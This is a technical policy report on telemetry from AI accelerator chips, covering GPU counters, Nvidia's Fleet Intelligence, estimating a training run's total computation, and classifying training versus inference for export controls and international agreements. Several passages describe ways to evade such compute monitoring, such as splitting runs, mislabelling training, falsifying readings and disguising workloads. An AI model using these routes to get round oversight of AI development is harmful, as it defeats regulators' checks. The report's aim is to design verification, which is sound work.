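# Telemetry requirements for AI accelerator chips and the coverage needed for effective monitoring

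## What accelerator telemetry is and why governments want it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of an AI model's computation. Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Sensors and counters on the chip record its power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy its arithmetic units are, and the host computer can read these figures while the chip is running. The readings are called telemetry when the chip or its host sends them elsewhere. Engineers use telemetry to find faulty chips, schedule jobs, run the cooling and bill customers. Some governments and researchers now want some of it sent outside the company running the chips, such as to a regulator or a foreign state, as evidence of where the chips are or what they are doing.

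A single accelerator cannot do much with a large model, so operators mount several in a server, join the servers with fast network links, and house the resulting cluster in a data center with heavy power and cooling equipment. In training, the chips run a large body of data through a model and adjust its weights, the model's internal numbers, until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running the same model takes a cluster of only a few. Most monitoring proposals start with training because a hundred thousand chips working together for weeks are much harder to hide than a handful. Barnett cautions that this sharp division between training and inference reflects current methods and may blur.

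This report refers to four parties. The chip vendor designs the accelerator and its firmware, and so decides what the chip can measure. The operator runs the machines and may be a large cloud company, a neocloud (a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI accelerators), an AI developer with its own data center, or a government. The cloud tenant rents capacity from the operator and chooses what runs on it. The verifier is the regulator, foreign state or appointed body that receives and checks the reports.

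They know very different things. The tenant knows what the job is. The operator may not, but it holds the records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists chip-hours, accelerator types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth among the data that cloud companies already collect for billing, service optimisation and fraud detection. The vendor knows which chips it made and who first bought them. The verifier starts with none of this information. One company can also fill several of these roles. When Google trains its own models on its own TPUs in its own buildings, for example, the company under scrutiny holds every record about the job.

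### Three purposes

US rules restrict the sale of advanced accelerators to China and a number of other countries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that smugglers and middlemen have still diverted chips to controlled countries on a large scale. To enforce these rules, officials need to know where a chip is and who holds it, while what it computes matters little. Ansari observes that the controls rely on checking the end user after the sale and noticing diversion through a third country, but provide no means of doing either.

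Most of the current demand in Washington is of this kind. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that some AI clouds outside the United States would have to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for confirming the identity and location of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* puts the software's reach at more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about the number that a single frontier developer may use for training. Days later, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defense bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three, wants a tag on every chip that leaves the United States so that officials can tell which country it goes to.

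A chip can sit lawfully in one country while a company from another rents it over the internet. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a Commerce Department rule, effective 19 November 2026, that requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centers that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China and certain other countries. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the department had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations. The tenant's identity now matters as well as the holder's, but it is found in customer records and can't be read from counters on the chip.

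A regulator who administers a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies, needs to know how much computation went into one training run. The location of the chips hardly matters. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Measuring a run's total is difficult because the work is spread across many chips. Ten thousand chips working for four weeks do as much computation as twenty thousand equally fast and equally busy chips working for two, and a chip's power and activity readings don't show which run its work belonged to. Somebody has to identify which chips worked on the run, and when, and add up only that computation.

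An agreement between states to limit or slow AI development would demand much more. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, analyses one such design. States would prohibit training above a compute threshold, move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centers, track chip production so that new chips go only to those sites, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Inference on existing models could continue. Each state would also let the others verify its compliance, because each would want to know whether the others were doing any undeclared training.

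Telemetry alone cannot settle that question, because the readings come only from chips inside the scheme. A hidden cluster sends no reports, so the verifier cannot tell it apart from no cluster at all. Barnett expects that some states might stockpile chips before an agreement took effect, or refuse to open military data centers. He adds that even a small untracked share could contain enough chips for a major training run. The verifier therefore needs a credible count of chips as well as readings from them.

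Telemetry is harder to use when states distrust each other. A domestic regulator can usually demand documents, send inspectors and question employees. A rival state can do these things only as far as the agreement allows, and it has to assume that the operator and its government would falsify the figures if they could. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, warns that the inspected state could leak strategically sensitive information by disclosing even basic facts, such as the location or capacity of its computing sites. To address these problems, an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), proposes measures that go far beyond forwarding the figures an operator already collects. It calls for installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers and building one mutually verified data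 center where the parties can run computations on sensitive evidence without exposing it.

### Why measure the chips

A government could oversee AI development by monitoring data, algorithms, researchers, finished models or chips. The case for monitoring chips is that they are physical objects and can't be copied like files. A seller can withhold them, an inspector can count them, and a large number of them need a building and a power supply that are difficult to conceal. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

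The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that frontier AI requires computing power, that the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that chip production is highly concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues identify Nvidia as the corresponding bottleneck in chip design. They also cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave almost all other electronics unaffected. Because the industry is so concentrated, one or two vendors could add a new measuring function to most of the world's future supply of these chips, but chips already sold would need a different approach.

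The weak point in this case is the inference from the amount of computation to the level of danger. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less computation, and the estimates that Barnett collects put the reduction at anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous capability takes ten times the threshold today, it will fall below the threshold in about two years at the low estimate and about seven months at the high one. Because the range is so wide, planners have to assume that the threshold will need to come down and that the monitoring scheme will need to cover smaller clusters as it does. Ansari also worries that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes the whole approach workable, may not last until the stronger measuring devices are developed.

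### Why developers' own reports fall short

The simplest way to learn how much computation a developer has used is to require the developer to report it. Ansari finds that the EU and the US have both relied on self-reported figures, that the UK depends on voluntary cooperation, and that none of the three has an independent technical means of checking the figures. Without such a means, a regulator cannot confirm that a reported figure is right or that the developer has disclosed every relevant run. It also cannot tell whether a developer has stayed below a threshold artificially, for example by splitting a run across reporting boundaries or by training a new model on the outputs of a larger one.

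This objection would stand even if every figure filed so far were accurate. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a developer that suspects its competitors of breaking a rule fears falling behind if it complies, so everybody may race even though all would have preferred restraint. An honest report does not remove that suspicion if nobody can check it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar view in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough and called for mandatory third-party testing. However, his proposal concerns tests of finished models and would not reveal a model trained in secret.

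The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting cannot replace external verification, but suggests it as one of the first steps because sophisticated on-chip methods would take years to reach enough of the world's chips. The Board also describes an intermediate arrangement in which a developer notifies its government before a large training run and the cloud company confirms the notice before granting access to the chips. This gives the verifier two accounts to compare when the developer rents the chips, but both accounts come from the same company if the developer owns the data center.

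### Demand from inside the AI companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later passed 1,300. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to design and train their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down now.

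Their reason is the same mutual suspicion. The letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, says each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had stated the condition for a pause more exactly in June: several leading developers in several countries would have to stop together, and each would have to be able to "verify that the others have actually stopped". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes the passage.

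The people asking for verification in the letter would themselves be subject to it, which is unusual and makes the letter stronger evidence of demand. But the letter does not specify any tool, and chip telemetry is only one candidate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, builds on the letter to recommend, among other things, that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Governments might not accept such measures. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), published some weeks before the letter, argues that the major powers would be unwilling to open their advanced hardware and software to foreign inspection, and that nobody could force a large state to comply even if its cheating came to light. Better measurement would not solve the enforcement problem, but it might make inspection more acceptable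 if the readings disclose little enough.

Looking for training first is also a poor fit for the letter's subject, because much of automated AI development is inference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and a chip doing that work is running a finished model. Barnett warns that systems able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. A verifier who counted only training runs would miss this part of the development that the signatories want to be able to pace.

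The least that a verifier would have to receive therefore depends heavily on the purpose.

| Purpose | Question | Minimum report |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Where is the chip, and who holds it? | The chip's identity, location and holder; under remote-access rules, also the tenant and its ultimate parent company |
| Compute threshold | How much computation went into one training run? | Which chips worked on the run, for how long, and how much computation they performed in total |
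| International agreement to limit or slow AI development | Is any undeclared training taking place? | An inventory of all large clusters, readings that separate training from other work, and evidence a rival can check that the inventory is complete |

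## What the chip measures, and how to compute a total from it

The chips can supply only part of these minimum reports, mainly physical readings of their own state. On an Nvidia GPU, the host computer takes the basic readings through NVML, the management library that comes with Nvidia's driver. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) selected nine of these readings for recognising training. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides all nine, and reading them once a second does not measurably slow the job.

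| Counter | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | % | Share of the last sampling period in which any program was running on the chip |
| Memory utilization | % | Share of that period in which the chip was reading or writing its main memory |
| Memory used | MB | How much of the main memory programs have reserved |
| Power draw | W | Electrical power going into the board |
| Temperature | °C | Heat of the GPU core |
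| SM clock | MHz | Speed at which the processing units run |
| Memory clock | MHz | Speed at which the memory runs |
| PCIe sent | MB/s | Data leaving the GPU for the host server |
| PCIe received | MB/s | Data reaching the GPU from the host server |

Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t Struct Reference* (2025) defines GPU utilization as the percentage of the last sampling period in which one or more kernels, the programs that run on a GPU, were executing. The name is misleading because most people would take 90% to mean that the chip did 90% of the arithmetic it is capable of. A GPU divides its work among many identical processing units called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. The A100, Nvidia's data-center model of 2020, has 108. A kernel that keeps one SM busy for the whole period produces a reading of 100% even if the other 107 do nothing. A kernel that runs on every SM but spends most of its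 time waiting for data also produces a reading of 100%.

Memory utilization has the same weakness, because it counts a low rate of reads the same as a high one. The sampling period varies from a sixth of a second to one second, depending on the product. On a chip with the shortest period, reading the counter once a second leaves five sixths of each second unmeasured.

The other counters are simpler. Power draw covers the entire board, according to AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*. It follows the amount of arithmetic fairly closely because switching transistors takes energy. Temperature follows power with a delay and depends on the cooling. Memory used is a poor guide to the size of a model, since many AI programs reserve most of the memory when they start. The SM clock matters because a chip that gets too hot or reaches its power limit slows its clock and does less arithmetic per second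 while remaining just as "busy".

Other vendors use "utilization" to mean different things. Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs* defines TensorCore utilization as the number of operations the unit performed divided by the number it could have performed. This is the share of peak arithmetic, which NVML does not provide. Google's equivalent of NVML's figure is the "duty cycle". If a regulator required every operator to report "utilization" without defining it, the figures for GPUs and TPUs could not be compared or added.

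### Finer counters

Operators who need more detail use DCGM, Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager, which reads counters deeper inside the chip. Nvidia's *Profiling* defines four that are useful to a verifier:

- SM activity is the share of time in which an SM had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all the SMs. The kernel that keeps one SM of an A100 busy would give a reading of about 0.9% instead of 100%. Threads that are waiting for memory still count as active.
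- Tensor activity is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were busy. These are the circuits that multiply matrices, and they do nearly all of the arithmetic in a large AI model.
- Memory activity is the share of cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's main memory. In practice it peaks at about 80%.
- NVLink traffic is the number of bytes per second that the chip exchanges with other GPUs over Nvidia's fast link, which connects GPUs in the same server or rack.

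On recent chips, DCGM also splits tensor activity by number format. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists separate counters for 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers. A verifier may not need DCGM to get this kind of detail. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that an NVML interface released in October 2022 provides SM, tensor and NVLink readings on Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and later ones.

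These readings are averages over an interval, which is one second by default and can be as short as a tenth of a second. Some chips cannot collect every counter at once, so DCGM switches between groups of counters and estimates each from samples. Nvidia's debugging tools need the same hardware counters, so Nvidia recommends that engineers pause DCGM's collection while they use those tools. During the pause, these readings are blank for every GPU on the host. A verifier who treated every gap as evidence of cheating would wrongly accuse many engineers who were only trying to speed up their code.

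Exact measurement is possible, but it is far too slow for continuous use. Nsight Compute, a debugging tool, can examine each kernel separately, but Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of a monitoring proposal that relies on it at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a job that normally takes one day would take 13 to 54 days. For now, a verifier has to estimate the amount of computation from readings that slow the job less.

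### Fleet Intelligence

The nearest working example of large-scale reporting is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as opt-in software that customers would install themselves, and said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, after trials with customers including the neoclouds Lambda and IREN. Nvidia offers it free to GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants. It supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not the A100 or anything older. The requirement for some overseas clouds to run it came only in November 2026.

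An operator installs a small program, the agent, on each host and enrols it with a token from Nvidia. The agent sends readings from DCGM and other sources to Nvidia's cloud, and the host appears in the operator's dashboard within about five minutes. The agent can read the machine's state but not change it, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can check what it collects. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also checks a signed statement of the chip's identity and firmware.

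Nvidia (2026) reports that the March 2026 version of the agent used under 100 megabytes of memory and less than 1% of the processor's time. That version could also write its readings to local files or send them to any server that accepts OpenTelemetry, a common format for such data. An operator could therefore send the same readings to a regulator without passing them through Nvidia.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists everything the agent collects. For each machine, the list includes:

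- permanent identifiers for the host and for each GPU, including the GPU's serial number
- the exact GPU model, driver and firmware versions
- private and public internet addresses, and the time of the last restart

For each GPU, the recurring readings include:

- power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory used
- total energy consumed since the driver last loaded
- SM activity, and tensor activity by number format
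- bytes sent and received over NVLink and PCIe
- memory errors, link errors and the causes of any slowdown

This list is more than Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters, and it contains most of what a verifier would need to estimate a single chip's computation. But a regulator with the whole list would still lack three things.

The most serious gap is that the telemetry doesn't link a chip to a training run. No field records which job a chip is working on, and the NVLink counter measures the amount of traffic without identifying the chips at the other end. Nvidia's *Device Queries* shows that NVML can supply the process IDs that the host's operating system assigns to programs on a GPU, but those IDs identify programs only on that host.

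There is also no field that identifies the tenant. Nvidia's stated reasons for collecting the energy total include learning which tenants use the most power, but to find that out, an operator has to match the readings with its customer records. The agent doesn't report a computation total either, so someone has to calculate it.

Location data is only a little better. The agent reports the host's public internet address, and the operator can assign the host to a "compute zone" such as a data center or a country. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes this assignment as a manual step in the dashboard, so the zone is whatever the operator enters.

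Other systems can link a chip's readings to a workload or customer. Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics* explains that Run:ai, Nvidia's software for sharing GPUs among jobs, adds up DCGM readings for each workload. Nvidia's *Telemetry and Observability*, a guide for cloud companies, recommends using timestamps and resource identifiers to match readings to tenants. Google's collector automatically attaches the customer's project identifier to TPU readings. An operator could therefore produce a report for each run without new hardware, but the verifier would rely on the operator's scheduling and customer records as much as on the chip.

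### From readings to a total

Compute accounting is the addition of all the computation that went into one training run. For each chip, the verifier needs three numbers: the peak rate in FLOP per second, the share of that peak the chip actually achieved, and the time it spent on the run. The run's total is the sum over all of its chips:

**total FLOP = Σ (peak rate × achieved share × time)**

O'Gara and colleagues write that US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 × 10¹² operations a second, in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% of that peak, a reasonable figure for a large run, each chip performs about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Reaching 10²⁶ operations at this rate takes 2.53 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,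 or about 70 million chip-hours. That is 29 days for a cluster of 100,000 H100s and almost ten months for one of 10,000. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take a tenth as long.

The achieved share is the hardest of the three numbers to get from a chip. Tensor activity comes closest, but the verifier has to correct it for the clock. In a sample run that Nvidia publishes, an A100 has a tensor activity of about 93% while performing about 253 teraFLOP/s. The chip's rated peak is 312 teraFLOP/s, so it achieved 81%. A clock of about 1.23 GHz instead of the rated 1.41 GHz would explain the difference, because the tensor cores were busy in most cycles but the chip ran fewer cycles per second. The verifier can therefore reasonably estimate the achieved share by multiplying tensor activity by the actual clock speed and dividing by the rated one.

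The operator should also multiply tensor activity by clock speed every second before averaging, because averaging the two readings separately can misstate the work done. For example, suppose a chip spends half its time at 90% tensor activity with a clock of 1.2 GHz, and the other half idle at 1.4 GHz. Multiplying the average activity by the average clock overstates the work by about 8%.

A tensor activity value of 20% could mean that a fifth of the SMs worked all the time or that all of them worked a fifth of the time. An engineer trying to speed up a program needs to know which, but the total is the same either way.

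### How wrong the total can be

The table below starts from the same 70 million H100-hours each time and changes one input.

| Input | Total |
|---|---|
| 40% of the BF16 peak, all chips counted | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Achieved share of 30% | 0.75 × 10²⁶ |
| Achieved share of 50% | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| NVML's GPU utilization of 100% used as the achieved share | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of its own peak (1,979 teraFLOP/s) | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
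| H100s in the form of PCIe cards (756 teraFLOP/s) | 0.76 × 10²⁶ |
| Half of the chips assigned to a different run | 0.5 × 10²⁶ |

A good-faith error in the achieved share changes the total by perhaps a quarter in either direction, which matters only for runs close to the threshold. Mistaking NVML's utilization for the achieved share is much worse, and a regulator could easily do so because of the name.

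Number precision can double the total. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and some developers now train partly in 8-bit floating point. Fleet Intelligence has separate tensor readings for 16-bit floating-point, integer and 64-bit work, but none labelled for 8-bit floating point, so the developer would have to declare its use. A verifier who relied on the BF16 figure in Nvidia's product tables would also get twice the correct total for ordinary training. That figure, 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the H100, assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers as zeros, which ordinary training doesn't do.

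The chip's total and the developer's total can also differ when both are correct. Training passes data forward through the model and then works backward to adjust the weights, and Rahman and Tajdari note that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results and recompute them later by repeating the forward pass. The chips then do four units of computation where a calculation from the model's design gives three. This makes the measured total a third higher, so a rule has to state whether the repeated computation counts.

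A calculation from the model's design is still a useful check. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with one trillion weights, all active for every token, reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. If the developer's figure and the operator's figure differ by much more than a third, the difference needs an explanation.

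Energy provides another check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 70 million chip-hours use at most 49 gigawatt-hours. If a site's chips used that much and its declared runs account for only half, the rest needs an explanation. The GPU's energy counter resets to zero whenever the driver reloads, so a report must also give the time of each reload, or the total will miss some of the energy used.

Most runs don't need this precision. Even at 100% of its 8-bit peak, an H100 would need 14 million chip-hours to reach 10²⁶ operations. Any run that uses fewer chip-hours is under the threshold, whatever share of peak it achieves and whatever number format it uses, so the operator only has to prove how many chips it used and for how long. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would stay below 14 million chip-hours for about eight weeks. The regulator can require detailed readings only for the few larger runs.

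Both the easy and the detailed test fail if the list of chips is wrong. This is the most serious error because, unlike an error in the achieved share, it has no natural limit. A developer who divides a run of 10²⁶ operations among ten declared jobs produces ten totals of 10²⁵, each correct for the chips it lists. Nvidia's data-center GPUs can also be split into as many as seven parts, so a single GPU may serve several customers at once. DCGM can report on each part, but only if the operator sets it up to.

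O'Gara and colleagues therefore think developers should be able to prove the make-up of the cluster separately. The host has information about its own connections but may not have it for the whole network, and a switch has information only about the devices attached to it. Nvidia's cluster-management software can show the whole network, which is enough when the operator cooperates, but the researchers doubt that a regulator could rely on it if the operator wanted to mislead.

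Two stronger designs would limit how many chips could work closely together, and so how much computation one run could contain in a given time. In the "fixed set", the manufacturer or operator groups chips into pods, and each chip has fast connections only to others in its pod. In the "adjustable cap", each chip has a cryptographic identity and will not exchange data with more than an authorised number of others. Encrypting the traffic between chips could enforce either limit. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic, but NVLink would probably need its own.

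Neither design is secure against a developer who trains copies of the model in separate pods. Each pod processes different data, and the copies only need to exchange averaged weight updates occasionally. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised chips could carry these updates between pods, so the developer would not need to tamper with every chip. Better methods of training across distant sites would make the problem harder because they need less communication.

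### From a total to the content of the work

A computation total does not show what a model learned. O'Gara and colleagues, whose paper came out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, distinguish three levels of proof, each giving more detail about the computational work than the last.

*Compute accounting* gives signed measurements of how much computation a run used. The chip needs a meter for clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and a private key to sign the readings. The verifier can use the matching public key to confirm that the readings came from that chip. A compute threshold requires this level.

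*Workload classification* distinguishes AI from other computing, and training from inference. It uses evidence such as the number of chips, how steadily they run near full speed, and how they communicate with each other. An agreement that prohibits large training runs but allows inference depends on this classification.

*Detailed workload verification* concerns the model and its data. A developer might prove that it kept certain dangerous material out of the training set or ran a required safety test, without handing over the model or the data. The researchers leave open how this would work on a large cluster. When a developer splits a model across many GPUs, only some of them handle the training data, so a proof from one chip covers only part of the process.

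The order is useful for deciding how much to ask of an operator, but it makes compute accounting look more independent of other checks than it is. A developer who wants to stay under a threshold can label some training as other work, so even a simple total may require classifying the work and identifying which chips took part.

### A minimum report

The following fields would be enough for each purpose if the readings were honest. "Current source" means the place where the information already exists.

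| Field | Export control | Compute threshold | International agreement | Current source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip serial number and exact model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fleet Intelligence |
| Legal holder | Yes | No | Yes | Sales and lease records |
| Location, with the date and method of the check | Yes | No | Yes | Operator |
| Tenant and ultimate parent company | Under remote-access rules | Yes | Yes | Customer records |
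| Chips removed, replaced or scrapped | Yes | No | Yes | Operator's inventory |
| Run identifier, with start and end times for each chip | No | Yes | Yes | Job scheduler |
| Number format | No | Yes | Yes | DCGM in part, otherwise the developer |
| Achieved share of peak | No | Hourly | Every second | Calculation from DCGM |
| Energy used, with driver reloads | No | For each run | For each chip and site | DCGM |
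| Total FLOP, with the method of calculation | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody yet |
| Nine NVML counters, NVLink and network traffic | No | Operator keeps them for audit | Every second | NVML, DCGM and network equipment |
| Gaps in the readings, with the cause | No | Yes | Yes | Operator's logs |

Export control does not require activity readings, so a report designed only for that purpose could leave out everything about the work running on the chip. Fleet Intelligence collects far more than export control requires, largely because Nvidia designed it for maintenance.

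For a compute threshold, the developer would declare the run and its number format, and the operator would supply the list of chips, their hours and the achieved share. The regulator needs the chips' serial numbers to check that no chip appears in two runs at the same hour, and that chips missing from one report appear in another. Hourly figures are enough for these checks, so the operator can keep the detailed readings to itself unless the total is close to the threshold or the developer's and operator's accounts disagree.

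Verifying an international agreement also requires readings from chips that are supposedly idle or running inference, so the verifier has to account for every chip-hour in the inventory, not only those in declared runs. This is the only purpose for which second-by-second readings would be routine.

The amount of data is manageable. At nine readings a second, each chip produces 777,600 readings a day. A single chip would produce as much data in a little over five days as Rahman and Tajdari collected across 1,404 runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips produces about 78 billion readings a day. At four bytes each, without timestamps or compression, that is roughly 310 gigabytes a day. The 29-day run in the example would therefore fill about 9 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Recording each chip's achieved share hourly would produce only 2.4 million values a day for the whole cluster.

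Operators would have to make a bigger change to keep the data for long enough. In its guide for cloud companies, Nvidia suggests keeping the readings that engineers use in daily operation for one to two weeks, and a separate archive for months to years. Fleet Intelligence keeps its data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change this. The same 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips would take 293 days, so an operator without the archive would have deleted almost all of the evidence before the run ended. A duty to keep the readings would have to apply from the first day of a run, before anyone knows whether the total will cross the threshold.

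## Telling training from other work

Under an international agreement, the operator will declare some chips as training and the rest as serving customers, running other programs or idle. The verifier then has to use the readings to check that none of the rest are training. This workload classification is possible because training includes steps that inference doesn't.

### Why training looks different

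Inference runs only the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass and an optimizer update. The backward pass computes a gradient for each weight, which is how much and in which direction changing that weight would affect the model's error. The optimizer update uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Because of the backward pass, training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens.

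The verifier can't use this factor of three directly because the counters don't show how many tokens a chip has processed. A chip serving customers at full load processes more tokens and can look as busy as one used for training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and calculated each one's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs per byte it moves to or from memory. In 101 of them, arithmetic intensity fell inside the range for training.

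How closely inference resembles training depends on the stage of inference. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates its answer one token at a time (decode). During decode, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, so decode looks quite unlike training. Prefill is dense arithmetic, and its intensity can match that of training almost exactly. A verifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time as well as how high they are.

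The optimizer update leaves the clearest trace of training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the electric current of one H200 from outside the chip while it ran 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. The update mostly moves data through memory and does little arithmetic, so the chip's electrical activity drops briefly in each training step. Their classifier sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. However, they took ten million readings a second, and a counter that the host reads once a second will usually miss such a brief change.

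Training one model across many chips leaves another trace. The chips usually work on different data, so they must exchange and combine their gradients before updating the weights. They compute, wait for the network and compute again, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which power falls by about 30% during each exchange. The gradient traffic stays on the cluster's internal network, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, so a verifier who watched only the site's internet connection would not see it.

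### What nine counters can detect

Rahman and Tajdari's study, from June 2026, tests how much of this survives in the nine NVML counters, read once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200:

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Image classifiers; language models of up to 70 billion weights |
| Inference | 352 | Language models of up to 671 billion weights; speech recognition; image generation |
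| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation; cryptocurrency mining; video processing; idle chips |

They divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. Most are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each counter. Others describe patterns over time, such as whether power draw repeats after a few seconds or memory use keeps rising.

A random forest then labelled each window. It consists of many decision trees, in this case 400, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests learned from labelled examples. The forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the window contains training. It labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. Logistic regression, which only adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.8%, which shows that much of the information is in how the readings combine.

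Recall and the false-positive rate matter more to a verifier than accuracy. The forest detected 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and labelled 3.06% of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate). Shortening the window to five seconds barely changed accuracy, so an operator would not have to wait long for a result.

The classifier also worked well on new hardware. Rahman and Tajdari left out one GPU model at a time, fitted the classifier to the other eight and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models. For the B200, the paper gives 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another. A regulator could apparently fit a classifier to examples from a range of chips and use it on a new one, although classifiers fitted to examples from a single consumer chip were often less than 50% accurate on data-center chips.

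These near-perfect scores show less than they seem to, because the test leaves out a chip model but not its programs, many of which also ran on the other eight models. When Rahman and Tajdari instead left out one ordinary workload at a time, an early version of the classifier averaged 97.6%. A new kind of job is probably a harder test than a new kind of chip, and real data centers run many jobs that the study did not include. One gap Rahman and Tajdari name is inference for many users at once, which large AI services run all day.

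Deliberate disguise lowers the detection rate, to between 43% and 100% depending on the method, when the classifier has no examples of that method.

The largest machines in the study had eight GPUs, a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because they need so much communication. This seems likely, but they didn't test any job that spanned more than one server. They also tested only Nvidia chips, so the results don't cover Google's TPUs or Huawei's accelerators. Every figure assumes that the readings are genuine, but an operator who controls the software could falsify them.

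More detailed measurement might reduce the errors, but Nsight Compute, the profiler used in *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), has an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%, which rules out continuous use. *Wave* uses it for a different purpose, to check whether a model running inference is as large or as small as its operator claims. The accompanying code, sept-usc's *Wave* on GitHub, takes its main measurements while the model generates just two tokens, so the slowdown is tolerable. A regulator could therefore run low-overhead counters continuously and reserve tools like Nsight Compute for spot checks.

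### How often an alarm would be right

An accuracy of 98.2% may not be enough to act on if undeclared training is rare. The false-positive rate applies to all honest work, and there could be so much of it that false alarms outnumber correct detections.

If 1% of the windows that the operator declared as non-training work actually contain training, then 100 out of every 10,000 do and 9,900 don't. The classifier detects 99 of the 100 and raises false alarms on 3.06% of the 9,900, or 303 windows. Only 99 of the 402 alarms, or about one in four, are correct.

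The same calculation for other shares of undeclared training gives:

| Windows with undeclared training | Correct alarms per 10,000 windows | False alarms per 10,000 windows | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

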